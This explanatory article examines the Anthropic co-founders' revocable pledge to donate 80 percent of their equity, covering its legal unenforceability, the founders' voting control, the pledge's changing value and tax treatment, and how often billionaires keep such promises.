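# The Anthropic co-founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their wealth

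## What the seven co-founders promised

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give 80 percent of their stake in the AI company to philanthropy. The pledge is voluntary and revocable, and the co-founders have not decided who will receive the money, how much, or when.

Anthropic makes the Claude AI models. Its founders left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to start it in January 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI. Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement a US company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before an IPO, became public on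 26 October and contains the company's most formal statement of the pledge.

That filing lists seven co-founders. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) uses it as the source for their roles and their holdings as of 30 September 2026.

| Co-founder | Role | Shares (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | 244.2 |
| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability research | 242.9 |
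| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | 242.4 |
| Jack Clark | Head of the Anthropic Institute | 242.3 |
| Daniela Amodei | President and board chair | 241.4 |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 240.6 |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | 231.8 |

The seven co-founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares, roughly 10 percent of Anthropic. Benjamin Mann has also worked there since its founding, and Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that people often call him a co-founder. However, he does not belong to the Founder LLC, through which the seven exercise their special voting rights, and Anthropic states that its references to "co-founders" exclude him. The filing therefore does not disclose his stake or any promise by him to give it away.

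The seven co-founders have promised to give away equity, meaning ownership of a company. Each holding is mostly shares, with about 1 percent in stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) and restricted stock units (shares that the company hands over on a schedule). An owner can donate shares without selling them first, and large donors often give them to a donor-advised fund or a private foundation. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. Gifts to it are irrevocable, the donor advises the charity on grants, and the law sets no minimum yearly payout. A private foundation is a charity that one donor or family usually funds and controls. It must pay out a certain amount each year and publish its tax returns. The co-founders could use either option or give directly to working charities, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be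 worth nearly $80 billion*.

### How the pledge became public

In an announcement of 18 October 2026, quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its co-founders "pledged to donate 80% of their equity holdings" when they founded the company. The public record starts later and is sparse at first. One online commenter recalled a mention in December 2024, a passing reference in a long video. In a discussion among donors that began in December 2025, one participant wrote that some of the founders had pledged 80 percent of their equity, and another replied that all of them had. These second-hand reports establish little more than that people close to the company's donor circles had heard of the promise.

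The pledge reached a wide audience on 26 January 2026, when Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay about the risks of AI, on his website. In a passage on what the rich owe society, he wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate "80% of our wealth". The next day, Fortune (2026) published a separate article on the promise and put the number of co-founders at seven. Nine months later, Anthropic restated the pledge in the S-1 as a promise by each co-founder to dedicate "80% of their personal equity in Anthropic" to philanthropic causes.

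### Wealth or equity

A pledge of wealth would cover everything a co-founder owns, including cash, houses and investments in other companies, while a pledge of personal equity in Anthropic would cover only their stake in that company. The press has described the pledge both ways. *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), an October Associated Press report published by ABC News, used "wealth" and miscounted the co-founders as six. Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), a November report from the same agency, used "equity".

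The equity version is better supported, because Anthropic used it in both of its October 2026 documents, one of them a securities filing, and the earlier online reports used it too. The difference may be small for now, since Anthropic stock probably makes up nearly all of each co-founder's wealth. It will grow as they sell shares and put the proceeds into other assets.

Neither version specifies the date from which to count the 80 percent, which matters most for shares already sold. Suppose a co-founder started with 300 million shares, sold 50 million and now holds 250 million. This person would owe charity 240 million shares if the promise covers the original holding, but 200 million if it covers the present one. Under the "wealth" wording, the cash from the earlier sale would also count, but at the sale price, which for a fast-growing company may be a small fraction of what the shares would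 fetch now. Lichtenberg found all seven co-founders listed as selling stockholders in the October filing, where Anthropic had left blank the number of shares each would sell.

It is also unclear whether earlier gifts count, though on the known facts the answer matters less. Dario Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds. If those shares count towards his 80 percent, he has about 191.6 million still to give. If the promise applies only to what he holds today, he has about 192.5 million. The difference is less than 1 million shares, or half a percent of the total. The ownership table has no comparable figures for gifts by the other six. The word "personal" also leaves it unclear whether the promise covers shares in family trusts and shares that belong to a spouse. The ownership table includes both, including about 264,500 options and stock units that Daniela Amodei's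 husband holds.

### Amodei's case for giving

Amodei presents the pledge as part of an answer to the job losses and concentrated wealth he expects from AI. Earlier technologies displaced workers from particular jobs, and those workers moved to similar ones, as farmers moved to factories. He expects AI to affect workers differently because it matches human thinking in general. It may disrupt entry-level work in finance, consulting and law at the same time, and it can also learn the new jobs that would normally replace the old ones. He predicts that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Meanwhile, the economy could grow very fast, with most of the gains going to the owners of AI companies and their suppliers.

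Amodei also argues that democracy rests in part on the economy's need for people to work. If that need disappears, ordinary citizens lose their leverage, and a small group may control government policy through its money. For comparison, he cites John D. Rockefeller, the richest industrialist of America's Gilded Age, whose fortune equalled about 2 percent of the country's yearly output. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Amodei can imagine AI producing personal fortunes well into the trillions. He fears a concentration of wealth "that will break society", though he does not object to people making a lot of money under normal conditions.

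He concludes that wealthy people have an obligation to help, and regrets that many of them, especially in the technology industry, have come to see philanthropy as inevitably fraudulent or useless. As counterexamples, he cites the Gates Foundation, the private charity that Bill Gates co-founded, and PEPFAR, the US government's programme against HIV and AIDS abroad. He credits programmes like these with saving tens of millions of lives in poorer countries. These examples show that large-scale giving can work, but they are weaker evidence that it can address the problem he has just described, because neither was designed to offset mass unemployment in rich countries or to spread economic power more evenly.

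Amodei appears to accept this limit. Philanthropy is fourth on his list of responses to job loss, after better data on displacement, steering business customers towards new products instead of job cuts, and companies looking after their own employees. Taxation comes fifth, but he gives it more weight than the private measures because, he writes, a problem this large will ultimately require government intervention. He favours progressive taxation, under which richer people pay a higher share, and would consider either a general tax or one on AI companies. He defends it on moral grounds, and also warns billionaires that if they do not support a good version, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". He does not specify a rate or what the state would tax in this passage, and elsewhere in the essay he criticises "poorly designed wealth taxes", so readers cannot tell which bill he would back.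 He describes all five measures as ways to buy time. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, judged the essay worth reading more for such remedies than for its warnings.

### Who stays in charge of the money

A common criticism of large-scale philanthropy, which applies with particular force here, is that it leaves a few rich people with much of their power over matters that everyone should decide. Donors choose the causes, the vehicle and the pace, while a tax would give those choices to elected governments. Dario Amodei's gifts are a small example. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei no longer owns the 4.6 million shares in donor-advised funds but still votes them under agreements with the funds.

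The best reply is that the pledge does not compete with taxation. Amodei asks for both, and no tax of the kind he describes applies to the co-founders yet, so for now they can only give the money away or keep it. Once they give it away irrevocably, they can't spend it on themselves or leave it to their children, even if they keep a say over which charities benefit. A donor who also argues for higher taxes on people like himself is more consistent than one who cites charity as a reason to avoid them.

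That reply deals with the money better than with the power. Amodei wrote that those at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power", but the pledge covers only wealth. The Founder LLC holds a single special share, the Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters that go to shareholders. Sataua points out that co-founders remain in the LLC as long as they keep at least 2 percent of the Class A shares (the ordinary voting stock) they held at the IPO. A co-founder could therefore give away 98 percent of that stake and lose no influence over the controlling vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, which limits what the seven can do alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, nevertheless concluded that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and the employees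 together can overrule the trust.

Founders of other companies often keep their stock because selling or donating it would mean losing control. Under the arrangement, Anthropic's co-founders would not lose control this way, so they have one less reason to delay giving.

### Two other programmes

News coverage often mentions the pledge together with two of Anthropic's own programmes. One is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which the company contributed 846.8 million of its own shares. That is 5 percent of all its shares, including those that options and convertible debt could still create. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The news site TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the IPO price, which would put the first addition at about $124.50 a share.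 The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay specific groups of people directly, such as workers displaced by AI. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a tax-exempt charity for flexibility, so the shares remain under the company's control until the fund distributes them. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the fund has announced no timetable for doing so.

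Under the other programme, the employee match, staff pledge some of their own equity to charity, and Anthropic adds three shares of company stock for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. A longer-serving employee who pledges 100 shares directs 400 to charity. About half the staff take part. Anthropic pays the match in Class N shares, which carry no vote while the company or a partner holds them but generally become ordinary voting shares when sold to an outsider. Other shareholders bear the cost. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic gave prospective IPO investors included a non-cash expense for this giving. The co-founders are reportedly not eligible for the match, so their 80 percent would not draw extra company stock.

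Anthropic says that roughly 20 percent of its shares will go to the public good, including those covered by the pledge. The pledge accounts for about 8 percentage points, since the co-founders hold 10 percent of the shares and pledged 80 percent of that. The fund accounts for another 5 points, and employee gifts and their matching donations make up the rest.

TechCrunch estimated on 19 November 2026 that Anthropic's charitable commitments could be worth $156 billion, not counting the co-founders' pledge. The estimate assumes a share price of about $95 and includes about $80 billion for the fund, $23 billion for stock that employees have pledged and $53 billion for the company's match. The Associated Press valued the co-founders' pledge at $112 billion at the IPO price, which would be additional. Canelakes calls the pledge the least certain of the channels, which is probably why TechCrunch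 left it out. Anthropic has already moved shares into the fund and filed written terms for the match, while the pledge is a statement of intent that the co-founders can withdraw. This difference in certainty is smaller than the totals suggest, because about half of the $156 billion is stock that a subsidiary of Anthropic still holds.

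## Whether anything binds them to give

Under the terms Anthropic has disclosed, no one can force the co-founders to keep the pledge. According to Canelakes, Anthropic stated in its S-1 that the pledges have no legal force and called them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of what the co-founders mean to do. A co-founder could therefore withdraw the pledge, reduce it or delay it for decades without breaking any agreement.

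Sataua reports that the co-founders could give to charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or "other philanthropic vehicles". That last phrase is broad enough to include a limited liability company such as the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, through which Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan do much of their giving. The owners of such a company can generally take their assets back out, so moving shares into one would commit a co-founder to very little.

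The cautious wording is an ordinary legal precaution. Investors can sue over a materially false statement in a registration statement, and a company that describes a pledge as revocable has not made a false statement if someone later revokes it. The wording is therefore weak evidence that the co-founders are wavering, but it does make the pledge much harder to enforce.

### When courts enforce a promise to charity

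American courts normally enforce a promise, however serious, only if there was consideration, meaning that the other side gave or promised something in return. A promise to make a gift usually lacks it. But courts have often wanted to help charities, and have found several ways to enforce promises made to them.

The best-known case is *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank*, which New York's highest court decided in 1927. Mary Yates Johnston had signed a pledge of $5,000 to the college, payable 30 days after her death, for a fund in her name to educate students preparing for the ministry. She paid $1,000 of it early, and the college set the money aside for scholarships. She later told the college that she would not pay the rest. After she died, the college sued her executor for the remaining $4,000 and won. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that by accepting the first $1,000,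 the college had taken on a duty to maintain the memorial fund. Johnston received that duty in return for her promise, which made the promise part of a binding bargain.

A charity can also win by showing reliance, which means that it acted on the promise, that the donor should have expected this, and that it would be unjust to let the donor back out. A hospital that starts building a wing because a donor has promised to pay for it has a good case. In 1989 the highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce a dying man's spoken promise of $25,000 to his synagogue. The synagogue had put the sum in its budget, but the court held that this showed only that it expected to be paid, not that it had relied on the promise.

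Section 90(2) of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* goes further in the charity's favour, since under it a charitable pledge can bind the donor even if the charity cannot prove that it relied on the promise. The Restatement is a summary of contract law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and courts may choose whether to follow it. Iowa's Supreme Court adopted the rule from a draft in 1974 and enforced a telephone company's pledge to a college. Maryland's highest court declined to adopt such a rule in 1979, and many states still look for consideration or reliance, so whether a signed pledge is enforceable may depend on the state.

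The co-founders' pledge would probably fail in all of them. Even section 90(2) applies only to a promise, and a statement that the speaker may revoke at will is hardly a promise in the legal sense. The pledge also names no recipient, only "philanthropic causes", so no charity can show that the money was meant for it. Johnston had promised her money to a particular college, which could sue for it. State attorneys general can step in when someone misuses charitable property, but shares that a co-founder has not given away are still private property.

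Reliance would be hard to show for the same reasons. If a nonprofit working on AI safety hired 20 people because it expected money from Anthropic's co-founders, a court would probably treat it like the synagogue that budgeted for a gift it hoped to receive. None of the co-founders would have promised the nonprofit anything, and the company has warned in a public filing that they may change their minds.

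A less conventional argument would rest on the co-founders' promises to one another. Some courts have found consideration where several donors pledged to the same charity, each counting on the others. Anthropic says that its co-founders made the pledge when they founded the company, so a co-founder who gave might argue that the others were obliged to do the same. But Anthropic has not disclosed any such agreement among the seven, and the language in the S-1 suggests that there isn't one. A co-founder also seems unlikely to sue the others.

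### Ways to make the pledge binding

The co-founders could bind themselves to give before choosing the final recipients. Founders Pledge, a charity for entrepreneurs, asks its members to sign a legally binding promise to donate a share of what they make when they sell their companies, and lets them choose the charities later. Anthropic's co-founders could sign a similar promise with the sponsor of a donor-advised fund, or transfer shares outright. The main options differ in who could enforce them and in how much the donor gives up.

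| Step | Who could enforce it | What the donor gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Signed pledge to a named charity | The charity, if state law supports its claim | The freedom to change the amount or the recipient |
| Transfer to a donor-advised fund | The sponsoring charity, which owns the shares; regulators if someone misuses them | Ownership, but not the ability to recommend grants |
| Transfer to a private foundation | The state attorney general and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | Ownership and private use, but not control over grants |
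| Irrevocable charitable trust | The state attorney general and usually any charity named in the trust | Ownership and the freedom to rewrite the terms |

A signed pledge is the weakest of these because the donor keeps the shares until it is time to pay. Charities also rarely sue living donors, since a lawsuit may scare off other donors. The pledge matters more after the donor dies, when the charity can claim against the estate, as Allegheny College did.

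A transfer to a donor-advised fund binds a donor much more strongly than a pledge, because ordinarily neither the donor nor the donor's heirs or creditors can take the shares back. But these funds have no payout rule, so the money could sit in the account for many years. A private foundation must spend roughly 5 percent of its investment assets each year, but its founder can chair the board, appoint relatives to it and choose the grants.

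A charitable trust could bind a co-founder most tightly to the pledge. Its terms could, for example, require the trustees to spend everything within 20 years or limit them to certain causes. The trust document would have to state that the trust is irrevocable, because in many states, including California, its creator can otherwise usually revoke it.

Some Anthropic employees have moved shares into donor-advised funds under the company's matching programme and cannot take them back. Most of the shares the co-founders have promised are not bound in this way.

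In an online discussion among donors, one participant proposed asking or pressing the co-founders to make their pledges legally binding. The main argument was that people struggle to keep promises of this size, even sincere ones, and the record of other billionaires' pledges supports this. A person's views and family circumstances can change over decades. Another participant suggested starting with wills, which would at least cover a co-founder who died before giving. This would be easy and would cost the co-founders nothing during their lives, but they could rewrite their wills at any time.

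Others in the discussion pointed out that some donors' finances and intentions are too complicated for a binding contract, and that even a supposedly binding pledge may prove reversible. Also, a donor's private foundation generally cannot pay an enforceable pledge that the donor personally made to a charity, because the IRS treats the payment as a benefit to the donor. A co-founder who plans to give through a foundation therefore has a good reason not to sign such a pledge.

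These are better arguments against a rigid contract than against any commitment at all. A co-founder who does not yet know which charities to support can still put shares into a donor-advised fund or a trust and decide later. The lockup is a more serious obstacle for now, since it restricts transfers of most of the co-founders' shares. But it does not prevent them from signing a promise that takes effect when it ends.

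### The shares Amodei has already given

Dario Amodei's gift of 4.6 million shares to donor-advised funds is the clearest example of an irrevocable step. The shares were worth about $380 million at the IPO price and made up about 1.9 percent of the roughly 245 million that Lichtenberg found listed for Amodei in the S-1. To reach the 80 percent target, Amodei would have to give roughly another 40 times as much as this gift.

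The gift is still much better evidence than the pledge because he cannot undo it. It does not show that any working charity has received money, since the funds may still hold all the shares. He has given up the money but kept the voting rights through proxy agreements with the funds.

### Giving without losing control

Those votes matter less than the Class F share, which the Founder LLC owns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that this share has no economic rights. It pays no dividends and cannot make a co-founder richer, so it is not part of what the co-founders have promised to give away.

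Under the LLC's 2 percent rule, a co-founder who held 240 million Class A shares at the IPO must keep 4.8 million of them to remain a member. Giving away 80 percent would leave 48 million, ten times the minimum, so keeping the pledge would not bring any of the seven close to losing their membership. The LLC's reported rules do not require members to give anything, so a co-founder would not lose membership for breaking the pledge either.

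The co-founders can lose control in other ways. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if a majority of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among the Class A shareholders. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the LLC for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the Long-Term Benefit Trust to run Anthropic after enough co-founders have left. None of this depends on how much they donate, unless one of them gives away or sells nearly everything.

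This is good news for readers who mainly want the money to reach charity. If the co-founders delay, they will need a reason other than keeping control, such as the lockup, taxes or uncertainty about where to give.

The same rule makes the pledge less impressive to a reader who worries about how much power a few people have over advanced AI, because keeping the pledge would not be evidence that the co-founders are willing to share that power. Their gifts would also widen the gap between ownership and control. Investors usually worry about such gaps because people who own little of a company bear little of the loss when they run it badly. At Anthropic the gap might have a benefit, since co-founders with less stock would lose less money if they slowed down a profitable but dangerous project. But even after giving away 80 percent, each would have shares worth about $4 billion at the IPO price,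 so they would still have a substantial financial incentive to continue such a project.

### How an outsider could check

No one can enforce the pledge, so outside pressure depends on whether people can see what the co-founders do. The fastest public record is Form 4, which company insiders must normally file with the Securities and Exchange Commission within two business days of a change in their holdings. Since 2023, this deadline has applied to gifts as well as sales.

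Rao (2026), *SEC Form 4*, shows the detail in these reports. On 27 November 2026, Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, used stock options to buy 830,000 shares at about $1.30 each and sold them the same day for between $90 and $92.24 each. The report, dated 1 December, also lists the 2,016,100 shares and stock units he still held directly and, separately, the options in a trust he controls. It marks the use of options with the letter M and a sale with S, and would mark a gift with G. The form does not require donors to name the recipient, but some do so in a footnote.

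Dario and Daniela Amodei have to file these reports because they are directors. Executive officers and anyone who owns more than 10 percent of a class of the company's voting stock must also file. Whether the other five co-founders must file depends mainly on whether Anthropic counts them as executive officers under the securities rules. If it does not, they could give away billions of dollars in stock without filing a Form 4.

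Anthropic's proxy statements, which it must send to shareholders before annual meetings, will provide a yearly check. They include a table of shares held by directors, top executives and large shareholders. Some of the seven may be missing, since all of them appeared in the S-1 partly because they were selling shares in the IPO. The table can also mislead because it includes shares that a person can vote but doesn't own, which is why Dario Amodei's donated shares still appeared next to his name. If he moved another 190 million shares into donor-advised funds under similar proxy agreements, his total might not change, and readers would have to find the gift in the footnotes.

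Private foundations disclose the most about where money goes. Their public tax returns, on Form 990-PF, list large donors, assets, and the recipient and amount of each grant. But with an extension, a foundation that uses the calendar year can file as late as November of the following year, so a gift made in January 2027 might not become visible until November 2028.

Much less is public about donor-advised funds. The sponsoring charity, which may have thousands of accounts, publishes the total they received and paid out and lists the organisations that got grants. It does not have to disclose which account paid for which grant, and the public version of its return leaves out donors' names. An outsider could learn from a Form 4 that a co-founder had given away 50 million shares, but not which charities received the money or whether it was still in the fund, unless the co-founder or a recipient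 disclosed it.

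## How much the pledge is worth and when the money could move

The pledge's value is 80 percent of the co-founders' shares multiplied by the share price. The S-1 lists 1.686 billion shares for the seven at the end of September 2026, so the pledge covers about 1.35 billion, or roughly 193 million each. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the IPO price and about $154 billion on the morning of 4 December.

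### From $21 billion to $154 billion

Except for January, every value in this table uses the S-1's share count.

| Date in 2026 | Basis | Share price | Value of the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Forbes's estimate of each co-founder's wealth | n/a | $21 billion |
| May to June | Last private funding round | $58.90 | $79 billion |
| 18 November | IPO price | $83.00 | $112 billion |
| 23 November | Closing price | $87.64 | $118 billion |
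| Later that week | Lowest price | $73.85 | $100 billion |
| 30 November | Closing price | $106.45 | $144 billion |
| 4 December | Price at 9:47 a.m. in New York | $114.44 | $154 billion |

The January figure comes from *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026), which cites Forbes's estimate that each co-founder was worth $3.7 billion. That estimate predated talks that reportedly valued Anthropic at $350 billion, nearly double its previous valuation. At the higher valuation, the pledge would have been worth about $40 billion.

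In the table, the 23 November close is from Canelakes, and the low and close after it are from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The latest price is from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), which also reports that the shares reached a record $124.17 earlier that morning. At that record price, the pledge was worth $167 billion, two-thirds more than at the previous week's low.

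The value of the pledge has therefore grown more than sevenfold since January, although the co-founders have promised nothing new. It could shrink just as quickly if the share price falls, so a charity that expects some of this money would do better to think of it as a number of shares than as a dollar amount.

### What the calculation leaves out

Lichtenberg found that the S-1's count for each co-founder includes 2,185,400 stock options. The ownership table does not give their exercise prices, the amounts the holder must pay per share. Even if all these options were worthless, the pledge would lose only about $1.4 billion of its value.

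The count also predates the IPO, in which each co-founder sold 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), which draws on the final prospectus. Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the IPO price supports that share count. Selling stockholders supplied 23,648,646 shares, which would be exactly 3,378,378 for each of the seven co-founders. Without those shares, the pledge is worth about $152 billion at the 4 December price. If the pledge covers what the co-founders held before the sale, they also owe charity about $1.6 billion of the proceeds.

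*Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts each co-founder's holding after the offering at between 237 million and 241 million shares. The S-1's count implies only about 228 million for Sam McCandlish, but the difference changes the value of the pledge by less than $1 billion.

Some coverage treated the sale as a sign that the co-founders were cashing out. In *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, Tangermann (2026) wrote that the sale looked bad but that no one could determine their motives. They sold about 1.4 percent of their shares, at a price set before public trading began. We can learn little about the pledge from the sale, since they kept nearly everything they had promised to give.

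When a company issues new shares, it dilutes existing owners, who each hold a smaller percentage of the company. Anthropic sold about 1.1 billion new shares in the IPO, including 147 million extra shares that the underwriters bought (Anthropic, 2026). The sale reduced the co-founders' combined stake from about 10 percent of the company to a little over 9 percent. It did not make the pledge less valuable, because investors paid $83 for each new share and the company received the money. Shares that Anthropic issues for less than they are worth, such as stock it gives to employees as pay, do reduce the value of existing shares.

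The calculation also assumes charities could sell all the shares at the market price. The pledge covers about 20 percent more shares than the IPO, which was the largest on record. Selling them within a few months would probably push the price down, especially if investors thought the founders had lost confidence. Spread evenly over ten years, the sales would come to about 540,000 shares per trading day, which the market for a company this large should absorb easily. But charities that sold slowly would have much of their money in a single volatile stock for longer.

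### Why donors give shares instead of cash

The co-founders paid very little for most of their shares, so nearly all of the sale price would be taxable profit. A Californian in the highest tax bracket pays about 37 percent of such a profit in federal and state taxes. Selling $100 of stock would therefore leave about $63 to donate. A deduction for the cash gift would offset some of the tax, but usually not all of it.

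If the same person donates the shares directly, nobody pays tax on the profit when the gift is made. A public charity, including the sponsor of a donor-advised fund, can then sell the shares tax-free and keep the full $100. A private foundation pays a federal tax of about 1.4 percent on the gain. For the whole pledge at the 4 December price, the tax on selling first could approach $57 billion before any deductions. Donating shares therefore gives the charities much more, but governments collect less than if the co-founders sold the same stock.

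Donors can also deduct the market value of listed shares they have owned for more than a year. But the deduction each year can't exceed 30 percent of the donor's income for gifts to public charities, or 20 percent for gifts to most private foundations. Donors can carry any unused deduction forward for up to five more years.

The limits would prevent the co-founders from using most of the deduction for gifts this large. Suppose a co-founder gives away 80 percent of their stock, worth nearly $22 billion, and sells the rest for $5.4 billion. If the sale were their only income, they could deduct at most about $1.6 billion of the gift. Spreading gifts over many years helps only if the donor has enough income in those years, so the deduction gives the co-founders little reason to give quickly or to keep the pledge.

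### When the co-founders can move their shares

The co-founders have the longest lockup of any Anthropic shareholders. Canelakes reports that it lasts up to 365 days from the prospectus of 18 November 2026, so it should end by 18 November 2027. It can end earlier, after Anthropic publishes its third-quarter results for 2027. Companies usually publish those results in late October or November, so an early release would probably come only a few weeks sooner.

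They can sell 29 percent of their holdings much sooner. Novaknown puts the date about 180 days after the stock's debut, in mid-May 2027, while Tangermann ties it to the first-quarter results, which companies usually publish in April or May. That 29 percent is about 480 million shares, worth $55 billion at the 4 December price. If the co-founders donated all of them, they would fulfil more than a third of the pledge within six months of the IPO.

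Lockup agreements often let a holder give shares away early if the recipient agrees not to sell them until the lockup ends. Anthropic's agreements appear to be stricter, at least for staff. Pollard reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until the spring. If the co-founders have similar terms, they cannot make large gifts of stock before then.

The lockup does not cover the cash from the IPO. Each co-founder received about $280 million before tax and could donate some of it now. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that at least one co-founder would give to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children, in the coming weeks. Pollard, who reported the remark, did not give an amount.

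### What the pledge could pay for each year

The amount available each year depends on how quickly the co-founders give and on the fulfilment rate, which is the share of the pledged money they actually give to charity. The figures below assume that the price stays at its 4 December level.

| Fulfilment rate | Spent over 5 years | Spent over 10 years | Spent over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $31 billion a year | $15 billion a year | $7.7 billion a year |
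| 50 percent | $15 billion a year | $7.7 billion a year | $3.9 billion a year |
| 25 percent | $7.7 billion a year | $3.9 billion a year | $1.9 billion a year |

Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so even the fastest complete payout would add only about 5 percent to the total. But if the co-founders gave everything over ten years, they would give more each year than the roughly $9 billion the Gates Foundation plans to spend in 2026. The pledge would also make up a large part of the new money that some people expect from AI. Pollard cites a May 2026 estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the valuations of leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy.

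A private foundation with $154 billion would have to pay out a minimum of about $7.7 billion a year, which is also the rate of the slowest complete payout. It could continue indefinitely if its investments grew fast enough, so the co-founders could keep the pledge in full by funding foundations that would still hold most of the money decades from now.

### How often billionaires keep such promises

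The best-known evidence on whether donors keep such pledges comes from the Giving Pledge, a campaign that Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010. It asks billionaires to promise at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. As Fore notes, critics say most signers have not followed through yet.

In *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank that favours higher taxes on the rich, compared Forbes's estimates of the American signers' wealth with public records of their donations. Of the 22 signers who had died, 8 (36 percent) had given away at least half of their wealth. Only one living couple among the original signers, Laura and John Arnold, had done so. Many of the others had become much richer since 2010, because their investments grew faster than they gave money away. The Giving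 Pledge called the report misleading and said its data on donations were incomplete.

The 36 percent figure is useful but rough. The sample was only 22 people, so the true rate for similar donors could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 57 percent. The researchers may have missed gifts, because estates can take years to settle and some people give anonymously. But they also counted donations to private foundations, which received most of the money, so a signer could keep the promise before working charities had received much. The figure is also the share of people who kept their promise, not a fulfilment rate, which is the share of promised money that was given. Someone who promised half their wealth and gave 40 percent would count as a failure, even though charities would have received most of the promised money.

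The co-founders have promised 80 percent, which is harder than the Giving Pledge's 50, and they are in mid-career, so they have decades in which to delay. But their target is easier to hit in one respect. A promise of 80 percent of their Anthropic equity covers roughly the same number of shares whatever the price, while a Giving Pledge signer whose fortune doubles has to give twice as much. A co-founder who gives away about 190 million shares has kept the promise, even if the remaining 20 percent later makes them richer than they are today.

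They also showed an interest in giving before they were rich. Pollard recounts that Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, as doctoral students, spent a car journey discussing which charities could do the most good. In a 2010 guest post for the charity evaluator GiveWell, Amodei wrote about his own donations, including $10,000 to GiveWell. These gifts are some evidence of sincerity, though giving away part of a student's income is very different from giving away $20 billion.

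For planning purposes, it seems reasonable to assume that the co-founders will fulfil 25 to 50 percent of the pledge over the next 20 years. This is a judgement based on a small and imperfect record, and they could easily do better or worse.

### How soon the co-founders might give

Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he thinks AI donors may act faster, because their wealth comes with a sense of both "extreme peril" and great promise, which should make them feel more urgency than earlier donors did.

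That argument is plausible for Anthropic's co-founders, who say publicly that AI may transform society within years. If they are right, a grant in 2045 may come too late to affect how the change goes. But the same belief could lead them to wait. In online discussions among donors, one participant suggested that the co-founders might hold their money for a critical period after 2027, and that they have strong incentives to put most of their capital into winning the AI race. Another worried that people this busy would keep postponing their decisions until AI had transformed the world.

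Even donors who want to move quickly need good places to send the money. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that matches funders with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" and does not happen automatically. The Gates Foundation employs roughly 2,000 people to distribute its billions. MacKenzie Scott, the novelist and former wife of Amazon's founder, has given away more than $26 billion since 2019 with far fewer people, mostly in large grants that charities can spend as they choose. The co-founders could do the same where established charities have room to grow, but this would work less well in a field with few organisations ready to absorb so much money.

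Forecasts in the online discussions have mostly been cautious. One participant guessed that everyone at Anthropic together would donate between $250 million and $1 billion. Others replied that this ignored the co-founders' pledge and the company's matching programme. The critics look closer to the truth so far, since TechCrunch estimates that employees alone have pledged $23 billion in stock, though most of it has yet to reach working charities.

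A sceptic in another discussion argued that billionaires constantly talk about the great things they will do with their money, and wanted the seven co-founders to sell $1 billion of stock between them and donate the proceeds. The co-founders have since sold nearly twice that much in the IPO, so they have the cash. The sceptic also offered an even bet that Dario Amodei would donate less than $1 billion before June 2027, counting gifts to any registered charity. Someone else replied that all seven were probably worth more than $10 billion each, so others might give a lot even if Amodei did not, though their decisions would probably be related.

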